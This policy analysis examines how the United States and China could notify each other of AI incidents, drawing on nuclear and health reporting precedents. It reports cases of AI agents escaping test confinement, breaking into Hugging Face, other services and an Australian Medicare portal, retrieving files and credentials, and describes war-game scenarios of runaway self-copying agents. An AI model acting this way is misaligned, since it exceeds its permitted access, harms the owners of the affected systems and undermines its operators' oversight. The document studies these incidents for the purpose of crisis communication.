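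The duty in the 1971 agreement can therefore fall on a government that has done nothing wrong and does not understand what has happened. For less dangerous unexplained nuclear incidents, each side "may inform the other Party or request information". The agreement also requires advance notice of planned missile launches in the other country's direction. The United States and China have no equivalent agreement. Ruhl suggests one for AI, with advance notice of major training runs and new military systems. Advance notice would be much harder to negotiate than the accident clause, because it would reveal plans even when nothing had gone wrong.

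The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident bases its reporting requirement on an accident's physical effects. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, when the Soviet Union had said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the fallout. The convention (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It covers facilities and activities such as reactors, waste sites and nuclear transport, but not weapons, though governments may also report other accidents.

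The convention requires governments to report accidents at companies under their "jurisdiction or control". This wording is useful for AI because an American company might run its agent on servers in Singapore. If the duty depended on where the event took place, Washington could argue that Singapore should report it.

The International Health Regulations rely on a decision procedure. Each government must assess health events on its territory and notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of those that may be an international emergency, according to the amended text published by the Council of the European Union. WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* sorts the events in three ways. Governments must always report an unusual case of smallpox, wild polio, a new type of human influenza or SARS. They must always assess outbreaks of certain other diseases, including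 cholera and Ebola. They must also assess anything else of possible international concern, even if the cause is unknown. The assessment asks four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two yes answers oblige the government to report. An outbreak can therefore qualify before anyone knows whether it will spread.

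The rule catches most events that matter, but it also flags many that don't. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) tested it on 175 past disease events. An investigator applied the four questions using only what was known at the time, and three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern. The rule caught 44 of the 46 events of concern but also flagged 80 of the other 129. The investigator's answers matched the experts' 96% of the time on trade restrictions and 81% on spread, but only about half the time on seriousness. A government following the rule strictly would have sent 124 notices, nearly three for every event of concern.

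### Did governments obey?

The easiest part of the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow was giving notice of missile launches, because officials can plan these notices and sending one does not mean admitting a mistake. The two governments made the notices routine in a later agreement, which assigned them to Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

The record on false alarms is much weaker. In November 1979 American warning computers falsely showed a large Soviet attack. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter after the story reached the press. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported American missiles, and the Soviet government kept this secret for years. Either government could argue that the duty never applied because its officers had resolved the alarm before it created a risk of war. The wording is weak because it lets a country that nearly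 started a war by mistake decide for itself that there was no real risk.

Governments seem to follow the nuclear accident convention when an accident is too obvious to hide. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, and both the United States and China have joined. Japan told the International Atomic Energy Agency about trouble at the Fukushima plant on the day of the 2011 tsunami. But in the autumn of 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported an accident. Most of the evidence pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source. The levels over Europe were too low to be dangerous, which made it easier to say that no report was required.

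COVID-19 was a harder test for the health rules. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China picked up a public notice from Wuhan's health commission about pneumonia of unknown cause. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day. The authorities reported 44 cases on 3 January but did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* identifies gaps in the information China first shared and attempts by authorities to discipline people who had spoken publicly about the outbreak.

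A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause was unusual and potentially serious, so it probably met the test before anyone knew how it spread. Local officials had reasons to keep bad news from their superiors and the public, which was a bigger problem than ambiguous wording and one that an international rule could do little about.

Governments tightened the rule anyway. Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* describes a new explicit duty to report clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* explains that the decision procedure is changing to detect unknown outbreaks better. These changes remove one excuse for delaying a report. An AI trigger should also include incidents whose cause is still unknown, since investigators may need days to learn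 which model was involved.

Even governments that are willing to report may require internal approval first. In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed 133 of the national offices that send health notices. About 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before sending one. Some also feared causing needless alarm, press attention or trade restrictions, although more than 40% had none of the worries the survey listed. According to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, Britain's office seeks the health ministry's approval even for a confirmed case of a disease that it must always report.

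It is unclear how often governments use the four questions. In Anema and colleagues' survey, 77% of the offices said they always or usually did. But Edelstein and colleagues quote another review that found little evidence of frequent or routine use. The survey answers may be too favourable because they came from the people responsible for following the procedure.

### Two events from 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure earlier that week. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

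At first Hugging Face did not know whose model had carried out the attack. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the attackers could have used either a company's hosted model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. By 22 July OpenAI had acknowledged that the agent was its own. The agent had escaped confinement during a security test and reached the internet (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Later that month OpenAI disclosed that it had also accessed four other public services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). Lim and Kok describe a swarm of 700 agents.

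The second event involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before sites were repaired. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass attack.

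The table adapts the four health questions to AI and applies them to both events. The answers are judgements, and a Chinese official might reasonably give different ones.

| Adapted question | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 30 July | PHP, before the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the harm be serious? | Probably not, on the known damage | Probably not, on the known damage | Yes, given how many websites use PHP |
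| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Arguable; critical flaws are common, but rarely this widespread |
| Is there a significant risk that it will reach systems in the other country? | Unclear; attacker unknown | Yes while the agent was active; it had reached four more services | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk that a government will restrict products, data or network links? | Low | Low | Low, though some websites limited access themselves |
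| Yes answers | 1, or 2 if spread seemed likely | 2 | 2 or 3 |

### Where the answers go wrong

The Hugging Face intrusion is close to the central case for an AI incident channel, since a company's agents had escaped its control and broken into someone else's computers. On 16 July, the decision to report would have depended on a guess about whether the attack would spread. Officials have very little experience with escaped agents on which to base that guess, unlike health officials, who have long experience with infections. Two weeks later it was clearer whether the attack would spread, but by then China could read about the incident in the press.

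It is also unclear what the United States should have told China on 16 July. Hugging Face is based in New York, and the agent turned out to be American. But an investigator who suspected an open-weight model could easily have suspected a Chinese one, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. American officials would have gained more from asking Chinese officials what they knew than from sending an alert. The 1971 agreement expressly allows one government to ask the other about an unexplained event, but the health test does not provide for such questions.

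The PHP flaw passes the test more easily, but applying the test to it gives a worse result. No AI system malfunctioned or attacked anyone, so the discovery was not an AI incident in the ordinary sense. A detailed notice before the repair would have given a rival government's hackers a way into a large share of the world's websites. An early warning may be justified if criminals are already using a flaw against both countries, or if the other side's models will soon find it anyway. But even a few days' head start can help those hackers, and a vague warning gives website owners nothing to install. The sensible time to send a notice is when the fix comes out, and the notice need only urge the other government to get people to install the fix quickly.

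Two changes would improve the test. The first is to consider only incidents in which an AI system acted without authority, failed, fell into the wrong hands or helped someone carry out an attack. This would exclude the PHP flaw at the discovery stage, though a later AI-assisted attack through it would still count. The second is to replace the question about trade restrictions with one taken from the 1971 agreement, about whether either government could mistake the event for a deliberate act by the other. Trade restrictions were the easiest of the four health questions to predict, but confusion about who is attacking is the more urgent danger between the United States and China.

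With both changes, the July intrusion would qualify on the first day, since it was unusual and an American official could have suspected China. But to answer the new question, officials have to predict how a foreign government will interpret an event, and they may guess wrong when that government is most suspicious.

Elmgren and Koh's definition already has a similar entry condition. It covers malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour that endangers life or property and requires an "urgent large-scale response". It would exclude the PHP discovery. It would probably also exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, because one company seems to have contained the known damage. The definition suits a line that officials use only for disasters, but it would not require them to discuss the smaller escapes that might come before one.

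### Many notices or few

The usual argument for a low threshold is that it gives officials practice using the channel. Officials who exchange notices every month learn each other's names and vocabulary, and they notice quickly when a message goes unanswered. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges for this reason. A high threshold could leave the line unused for years, and the first real message would then go to someone who had never received one. It is unclear what became of the cyber hotline, which gives some support to this worry.

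The United States and China can practise using a channel without sending many incident notices. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the American and Russian centres test their line with human contact every two hours. These test messages reveal nothing about either side's accidents. Washington and Beijing could also exchange information that is already public. Kyle Chan of Brookings has proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including discussion of publicly known incidents (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Each side could learn how the other describes an incident without disclosing anything new.

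Frequent notices carry risks. Each one can reveal what a model can do, how its developer lost control of it, or what the sender's intelligence agencies can detect. An American company might also delay telling its own government about an accident if it expected the details to reach Beijing. And if two in three notices turn out to be unimportant, as in Edelstein and colleagues' study, recipients may stop reading them closely. The researchers thought false alarms were acceptable while the number of notices stayed low. That seems right for a new AI channel too, but the number may not stay low for long if agents keep escaping from tests.

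A high threshold also makes every message alarming. If the rule covers only disasters, the other side may take a cautious call about a small but strange event to mean that the caller thinks a disaster is under way. Officials might then avoid the line in the early hours of an incident, when a quiet question would be most useful. Labelling some messages as "for information" would help, provided both sides had already used the label in ordinary exchanges.

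### A duty or a choice

All three older systems require some notices and allow others. Elmgren and Koh prefer an entirely voluntary channel, which would be easier to agree on. The Trump administration, already wary of global AI governance, formally rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations in July 2025. Under mandatory reporting, Beijing would also have to accept that a Chinese company's failure could oblige it to send Washington an embarrassing message.

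If reporting is voluntary, American officials can learn little from China's silence. When an unusual attack is under way and China sends no notice, they cannot tell whether China knows nothing, is still checking, or has decided not to report it. A duty to report would make silence only slightly more informative, because COVID-19 showed that a government with such a duty can still delay or give incomplete information.

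The stronger reason for a duty to report is its effect inside each government. A mid-level official who discovers that an American AI agent is operating out of control in a Chinese hospital's network needs permission to report it. Under a voluntary rule, lawyers, intelligence officers and political appointees can all question whether reporting is wise. A duty lets the official answer that the president has already decided. The health offices' need for clearance shows that this effect is limited, but a duty is probably worth having for the few incidents where delay is most dangerous.

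The two governments could therefore adopt a short required list and a longer optional one:

| Incident | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| An AI agent is acting without authority in the other country's systems | Required, even if the cause is unknown |
| An autonomous weapon or vehicle is out of control near the other country's forces or territory | Required, over the defence ministries' line |
| An AI fault near nuclear command has caused activity that the other side could take for preparation to attack | Required, over the fastest line available |
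| Criminals using AI carry out an attack that looks like a state operation | Optional, with a right to ask questions |
| Someone steals or leaks a dangerous model | Optional; expected if criminals could use it against both countries |
| An AI system finds a serious flaw in shared software | Optional, normally when the fix is public |
| A dangerous AI incident begins in a third country | Optional |

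Under this division, reporting the Hugging Face intrusion would have been optional unless one of the four other services had been Chinese. That is reasonable for an accident between two American companies. The PHP case would have led to a short message on 21 October or none.

The required list could be a political commitment, like the rest of the September agreement, so it would not need a treaty. A list of three items, each of which could make one country think the other was attacking it, would be easier to defend in Washington than a general duty to report AI accidents.

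Neither side can know in advance whether the other reads a phrase such as "without authority" in the same way. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing group that would develop shared definitions and review incidents afterwards. The group could start by having American and Chinese officials separately classify the same twenty public incidents, including the Hugging Face and PHP incidents, and compare their answers. Two-thirds of the health offices in Anema and colleagues' survey wanted more practice cases of this kind. Any disagreements would show the officials which words to rewrite before an emergency.

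## Getting the facts across in time

Before one government can warn another about an AI incident, somebody has to notice it, find out roughly what it is and tell an official who is authorized to call the other government. Those steps can take far longer than the call. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, a close American ally, by email. Better contact arrangements would have cut only a few days from the end of that delay. A fast line between the United States and China could help contain an incident that spreads over days, but if an incident doubles in size every hour, officials could probably use the line only to explain it.

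### Six steps before the news is useful

Suppose an American company's agent gets into the computers of a power company in Wuhan and starts copying itself. The news has to pass through six steps before anyone in Beijing can use it:

- Detection: the developer, the power company or an outside security firm notices something wrong.
- The company's report: the developer's lawyers and executives decide what to tell the US government, and which part of it.
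- Checking: officials confirm that the event is real and that the agent is involved.
- Permission: somebody senior enough agrees to tell China.
- Pick-up: a person in Beijing opens the message and sees that it is urgent.
- Translation: engineers and decision-makers there get the message in Chinese they can act on.

A new channel between the governments mainly shortens the time the other side takes to answer. The president could also shorten the wait for permission to send a notice by approving notices in advance for a few kinds of incident. Neither change helps a company notice sooner what its own agent has done.

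Translation probably takes the least time of the six, but it can introduce a serious error. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a reader could take a report of an "AI safety incident" to mean an attack. A plain description of the event avoids this. Network addresses and the digital fingerprints of files need no translation, so a network engineer can start using them while the rest is being translated.

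### Why AI slows the first steps

Government satellites and radars can detect a missile launch, but the best evidence that an AI agent has left its test environment is on a company's servers. In *Infinite Potential*, a report on crisis exercises at the research organisation RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) point out that the US government would have limited means of monitoring a runaway AI and would need information from the owners and operators of the affected networks. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe exercises in which officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had the same problem, because they depended on whatever the developer chose to share.

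The companies may not know much at first either. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face intrusion until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. The records that would show such behaviour are so large that a government investigator without large computing resources would not get far with them. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for signs of similar incidents. Its own models did much of the reading, on around 7,000 dedicated processors. This cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

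An agent's unauthorised action can also look exactly like one its operator ordered. The victim can tell from its own records which commands ran and which files left its systems, but not what the operator asked the agent to do. The developer holds the record of that instruction, so the evidence of harm and the evidence of intent can be in different countries, and one of the two governments may have neither. Even an investigator who has seen the instruction could suspect that the company withheld another.

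### The Medicare portal

The Australian case shows how the delays add up. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model got into the non-public part of a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, ran commands there and retrieved internal files.

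Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates below are Australian.

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m.: the agent breaks into the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after looking back over "billions" of training and test runs.
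- 10 September, 2:42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September, 2:12 p.m.: the agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- 14 September: after the weekend, they begin testing whether the reported flaw is real.
- 15 September: they confirm it and inform Australia's national cyber security centre.
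- 19 September: the news reaches the prime minister's office.
- 24 September: the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach from New York.

Albanese dated the breach to 18 June in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). That is the same event, since it was still the 18th in California.

| Part of the delay | Length |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
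| Internal record to email | At least 29 days |
| Email to first reading | Almost 36 hours |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |
| Breach to the prime minister's office | 92 days |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days. Phoning a duty officer at Services Australia instead of writing to the public inbox would have saved about a day and a half directly, and might have saved most of a week. The email's subject was a "security vulnerability", which is how outsiders report ordinary bugs, so the staff treated it as one and spent their first working day checking whether the flaw existed. A duty officer who heard that an AI agent had already used the flaw would have had good reason to call someone senior that night.

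The case was also easier than a Chinese one would be. The United States and Australia are allies, and OpenAI wrote directly to the victim in English, so nobody had to translate the message or persuade Washington to pass it on. Even so, the first Australian journalists to hear of the breach asked Albanese whether a state actor was behind it. He answered that the government had been establishing the facts. Chinese officials would ask the same question and have less reason to accept an innocent explanation.

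The late notice seems to have done little practical damage. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregate statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). But OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. A government that learns this has reason to suspect it has missed other incidents. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

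### What companies must report, and how fast

Australia had no rule that required OpenAI to report the breach sooner, though its government is considering one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome it. Several other governments have already set reporting deadlines. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's law and the European Union's code of practice both mention loss of control. The details differ a lot.

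| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | A new state office | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | Act: "without undue delay"; code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
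| China's cybersecurity incident rules | In force since 1 November 2025 | Sector, police or internet regulators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators |

California's deadline under SB 53 runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so in the Medicare case it could not have started before August. The law probably would not have required a report of the breach anyway. It covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers stolen model weights that lead to injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that copies files from a foreign government may set off a diplomatic crisis without meeting any of these criteria.

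New York's deadline is shorter, but it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and a cautious legal department can delay that determination. The final text borrows heavily from California's, so it may also exclude an intrusion abroad that causes no deaths or injuries. Both laws require developers to report to a state office. California's office may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to. An incident could therefore be reported in Sacramento some time before anyone in Washington hears of it, which would delay any notice to China.

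The European code is voluntary for companies, though most of the large American developers have signed it. It gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day rule comes closest to fitting the Medicare breach, and under it European officials could learn of an American agent's intrusion before the US government does.

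China's rules require much faster reporting, but they are meant for incidents that damage networks, systems or data in China and exceed a threshold, such as the leak of personal data on a million people. In the most serious cases, a provincial internet regulator has one more hour to tell the national one. The rules do not clearly require a Chinese developer to report that its agent has broken into a computer in the United States.

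In the case of the Wuhan power company, the two countries' rules could let Beijing learn of an attack well before Washington. The utility would count as critical infrastructure, so it would have an hour to report a serious attack, and its regulator would have half an hour to tell the national authorities. Beijing could therefore know within 90 minutes of the utility noticing. The American developer might have 15 days to tell California, or no duty to tell anyone. The first message would probably be a question from Beijing to an American official who knew nothing about the attack and needed to reach the developers at once. A list of night-time phone numbers for perhaps a dozen companies would speed up the response more than a better hotline would.

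### How fast is fast enough?

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the incident is growing. If the number of affected computers doubles at a steady rate and nobody slows it, the number grows during a delay by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. For example, if the agent was on 100 computers when the developer noticed it and the number doubled every six hours, it would be on about 126 computers after two hours and 25,600 after 48 hours, which is eight doublings.

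| Doubling time | Growth in 2 hours | In 24 hours | In 48 hours | In 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 times | 16.8 million times | Everything it can reach | Everything it can reach |
| 6 hours | 1.26 | 16 | 256 | Everything it can reach |
| 1 day | 1.06 | 2 | 4 | 32,768 |
| 1 week | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 4.4 |
| 1 month | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.4 |

The 24-hour and 48-hour columns match the Defense Telephone Link's periods for answering a request and completing a call, and the last column matches California's ordinary deadline. The very large numbers are not predictions, because growth slows as the agent runs out of vulnerable machines and owners start unplugging their machines.

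If a hotline cuts the delay in communication from 48 hours to two, an incident that doubles every six hours will be about 200 times smaller when the message arrives, and one that doubles daily will be about four times smaller. An incident that doubles weekly will be only about a fifth smaller, so an ordinary embassy letter would work nearly as well.

Infections by the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, too fast for a call between officials to help contain them. Only automatic defences and software fixes installed beforehand can limit the damage from such an outbreak. Officials can use the call only to explain what happened afterwards.

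As a rough guide, a warning helps with containment if the whole chain, including the time the recipient needs to act, takes less than about one doubling time. Suppose American officials need two hours to deliver a usable message and Chinese network operators need another four to block the agent. An incident with a six-hour doubling time would double once in that time, which is bad but manageable. If the developer had needed three days to notice the incident, it would have doubled twelve times before anyone could send a warning.

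Detection matters even more for slow incidents. An agent that doubled every week would grow about 210-fold in 54 days, the time OpenAI may have needed to find the Medicare breach. A government that wanted to limit such an incident would be better off paying for monitoring inside companies than for equipment in Beijing. OpenAI has taken a small step in this direction. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for reporting safety issues, which the company was then introducing.

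The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the doubling time, which officials can estimate from two counts. If the agent was on 40 machines at noon and 160 at midnight, it doubled twice in twelve hours, so its doubling time was six hours. But early counts may mislead because the number of known victims rises when investigators look harder. OpenAI's count went from one company in July to more than 100 organisations by October, and much of that rise came from searching old records. Officials who mistook the increase for spread would have thought the incident was still growing after it had ended.

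The recipient must also have something useful to do. China's help adds nothing to containment if the developer can switch off every copy of the agent from its own offices. But if the agent has copied itself to Chinese servers, only the servers' owners or the Chinese authorities can switch it off there, so Washington should send the warning before finishing its own investigation.

An explanation can also have a deadline. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States is attacking their power grid, they may decide how to respond within hours. The time to call about an incident that looks like sabotage is before that decision, even if the incident doubles in size only once a month.

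### Exercises in not knowing who did it

RAND tested how American decision-makers might behave when they do not know who is attacking. Smith and colleagues report on four runs of one scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour exercise, participants played the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser asked them to recommend a course of action.

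In the first half, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks in other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, are spreading worldwide, and have begun taking over factories.

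In all four runs, the players asked who had done it and whether China was involved. Their answers led to plans that could not go together:

| Suspected attacker | What the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
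| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread |

Sending forces towards Taiwan would make it very hard to ask Beijing for help with its networks the next day, so the United States could lose the partner it most needed if it guessed wrong. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive responses.

They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Governments can start these in the first hour, while investigators are still working.

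The evidence has limits. Of the 50 people who took part across the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Nine of the twelve people in the third run were junior analysts, and only the last group, of eleven, consisted entirely of current or former officials. Everyone played an American, so the exercise cannot show whether a call from Beijing would have changed anyone's mind. The scenario also revealed the culprit after a week, while a real investigation might take much longer or never reach a firm answer. Still, real advisers would face the same incompatible choices, and the basic finding does not depend much on who took part.

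In three exercises that Shamir and colleagues published in July 2026, groups of fifteen to twenty senior European officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival company released an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download. The ministers had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The scenario involved misuse, so it offers little evidence about runaway agents, but the argument over thresholds would come up in either case.

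In the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, described in its *Responding to the Unknown*, players had ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, and then signs of foreign interference appeared. This combination is especially awkward for anyone running a channel to Beijing, because the Chinese government could be a fellow victim or the cause.

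### What investigators can establish first

Officials under pressure can attribute an attack more easily if they separate four questions that people tend to ask as one. The first is where the attack came from technically. The victim can often see the network addresses quickly, though an attacker can rent servers almost anywhere. The second is which model was acting. The Medicare agent was an internal model, so an outsider could not have identified it by comparing its behaviour with public products, and Australia needed OpenAI to identify it. The third is who set the task, which also depends on the developer's records. The fourth is whether anyone wanted the harmful result, which is usually the hardest to settle.

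A government can share an answer to one question before it has the others. Within an hour, for example, American officials could usefully report that the traffic came from servers in Virginia and that they have asked the company that rents them out to shut them down. Confirming that no American official ordered the attack takes longer, because somebody has to check with agencies that keep their operations secret even from colleagues. Confirming that no American model was involved could take weeks, so a statement to that effect on the first day would be a guess.

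In RAND's scenario, reports of similar attacks abroad were a useful clue because a country is less likely to wreck its own power stations. If Chinese and American officials had compared what had been hit in their countries in the first few hours, each side might have found some reason to doubt that the other was responsible. This evidence would be imperfect, since an attacker could stage some damage at home, but officials could make the comparison without access to either side's intelligence sources.

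### Tell them early, or get it right?

Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI waited because it wanted more of the facts before speaking to the people affected. This instinct is common and has some merit. A wrong first report can lead the recipient to check the wrong machines, or make the sender look dishonest. The other government may also leak an early admission or use it against the company.

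But the extra time did not make OpenAI's message accurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Eighteen days later, the company corrected this in its public account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Gibson's report of that account shows that the model had retrieved credentials. Australia had waited at least 29 days for information that was still wrong about this, which matters because an intruder with credentials may be able to return to the network.

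Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Kwon concluded that "it is better to inform even with partial information". That is probably true for China too, although a rival government would make more of any mistake than Australia did. If Chinese investigators found an American agent in a power company's network, then learned that the agent's developer had known for a month and had not explained the delay, they could reasonably suspect that the developer had spent the month preparing a story.

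China's rules for companies allow an operator that cannot yet determine the cause or effects of an incident to report the basic facts first and add the rest later. The European code similarly calls for an initial report, regular updates and a final report. Two governments could do the same by sending what they have within a couple of hours, marking what they do not know, and giving a time for the next message even if there may be nothing new to report.

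How certain the sender should be depends on what the recipient is likely to do with the message. Blocking a list of network addresses for a day does little harm and is easy to undo, so a fairly weak suspicion is enough to suggest it. Disconnecting a port or a hospital can hurt people, so a sender whose message might lead to that should have better evidence or say plainly that it has little. The European ministers reached a similar conclusion about public warnings, finding specific, practical information for the people most exposed more useful than a broad alarm or silence.

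Waiting for firmer facts makes the most sense when an incident is slow, contained and unlikely to look like an attack. The Medicare breach met most of these conditions once the agent had stopped, and a few days of checking in August would have been reasonable. When an agent is still active in Chinese systems, a few hours of checking can do more harm than having to correct a mistaken warning. If the incident doubles in size every six hours, it will be sixteen times as large by the time officials who wait a day to be sure warn China.

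## Choosing who calls and getting an answer

When American officials cannot get an answer from Beijing in a crisis, it is usually because the people they called need instructions first or because the leadership has decided not to talk. Faster equipment solves neither problem. A permanently staffed desk in each country would help with the first, provided its duty officers could confirm receipt of a message without asking anyone. The United States and Russia have run such desks, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, since 1988, and kept them open after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If Chinese leaders are refusing to talk in order to show displeasure, duty officers may still be able to pass on facts, but they cannot make senior officials take a call.

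### Waiting for instructions

Chinese leaders normally settle on a position before their officials talk to the other side. After the balloon incident, Fortune (2023) described a system in which political leaders consult slowly and generals cannot talk to their American counterparts on their own initiative. According to Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Hawaii, senior PLA officers may speak to a foreign military during a crisis only after civilian party leaders have approved their talking points.

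Freeman and McFarland point out that lower-level Chinese officials also take a personal risk when they deal directly with a foreign government, because they could be accused of being under foreign influence. So they don't want to talk to the Americans until the leadership has consulted everyone relevant and chosen a response, which can take days.

Little is publicly known about what happens to a message once it reaches Beijing. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment scholar who used to work in Beijing, outlined the process in an interview with Mishra (2024), in *China*. A telecommunications directorate in the party's central office typically receives messages on the presidential line. The same directorate reportedly also receives messages on the defence lines and decides which military office should get them. If that is right, a call to the defence ministry goes through the party's political centre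 first, and its speed depends heavily on what the staff there are allowed to do.

The Hainan collision is the best evidence for this explanation, since Chinese participants later admitted they had five conflicting reports and had not known what to do. But Chinese officials do not wait for the top leadership on everything. The Chinese space agency's message to NASA in October 2025 arrived in time for both sides to act on it. It covered one technical matter and did not commit China to anything beyond moving its own satellite. Leaders probably find it easier to delegate a message like that than a conversation about who was at fault.

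### Silence on purpose

Officials who are waiting for instructions may delay a call, but they have less reason to refuse one. After the balloon incident, the Chinese defence ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for a call. A government that was still collecting facts would not need to blame the caller.

Beijing has done the same to Taiwan. Zhao recalls that the two sides of the Taiwan Strait opened a high-level hotline in 2015, under a Taiwanese president who favoured closer ties. Beijing suspended it the next year, after Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party took office. China stopped communicating because it disliked the new government, not because of an accident or misunderstanding.

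Doshi (2020) reported that Beijing had indicated it would stop making the whole military relationship depend on political ties. Less than two years later, it cancelled the military talks over Pelosi's visit, so an informal assurance of this kind is worth little.

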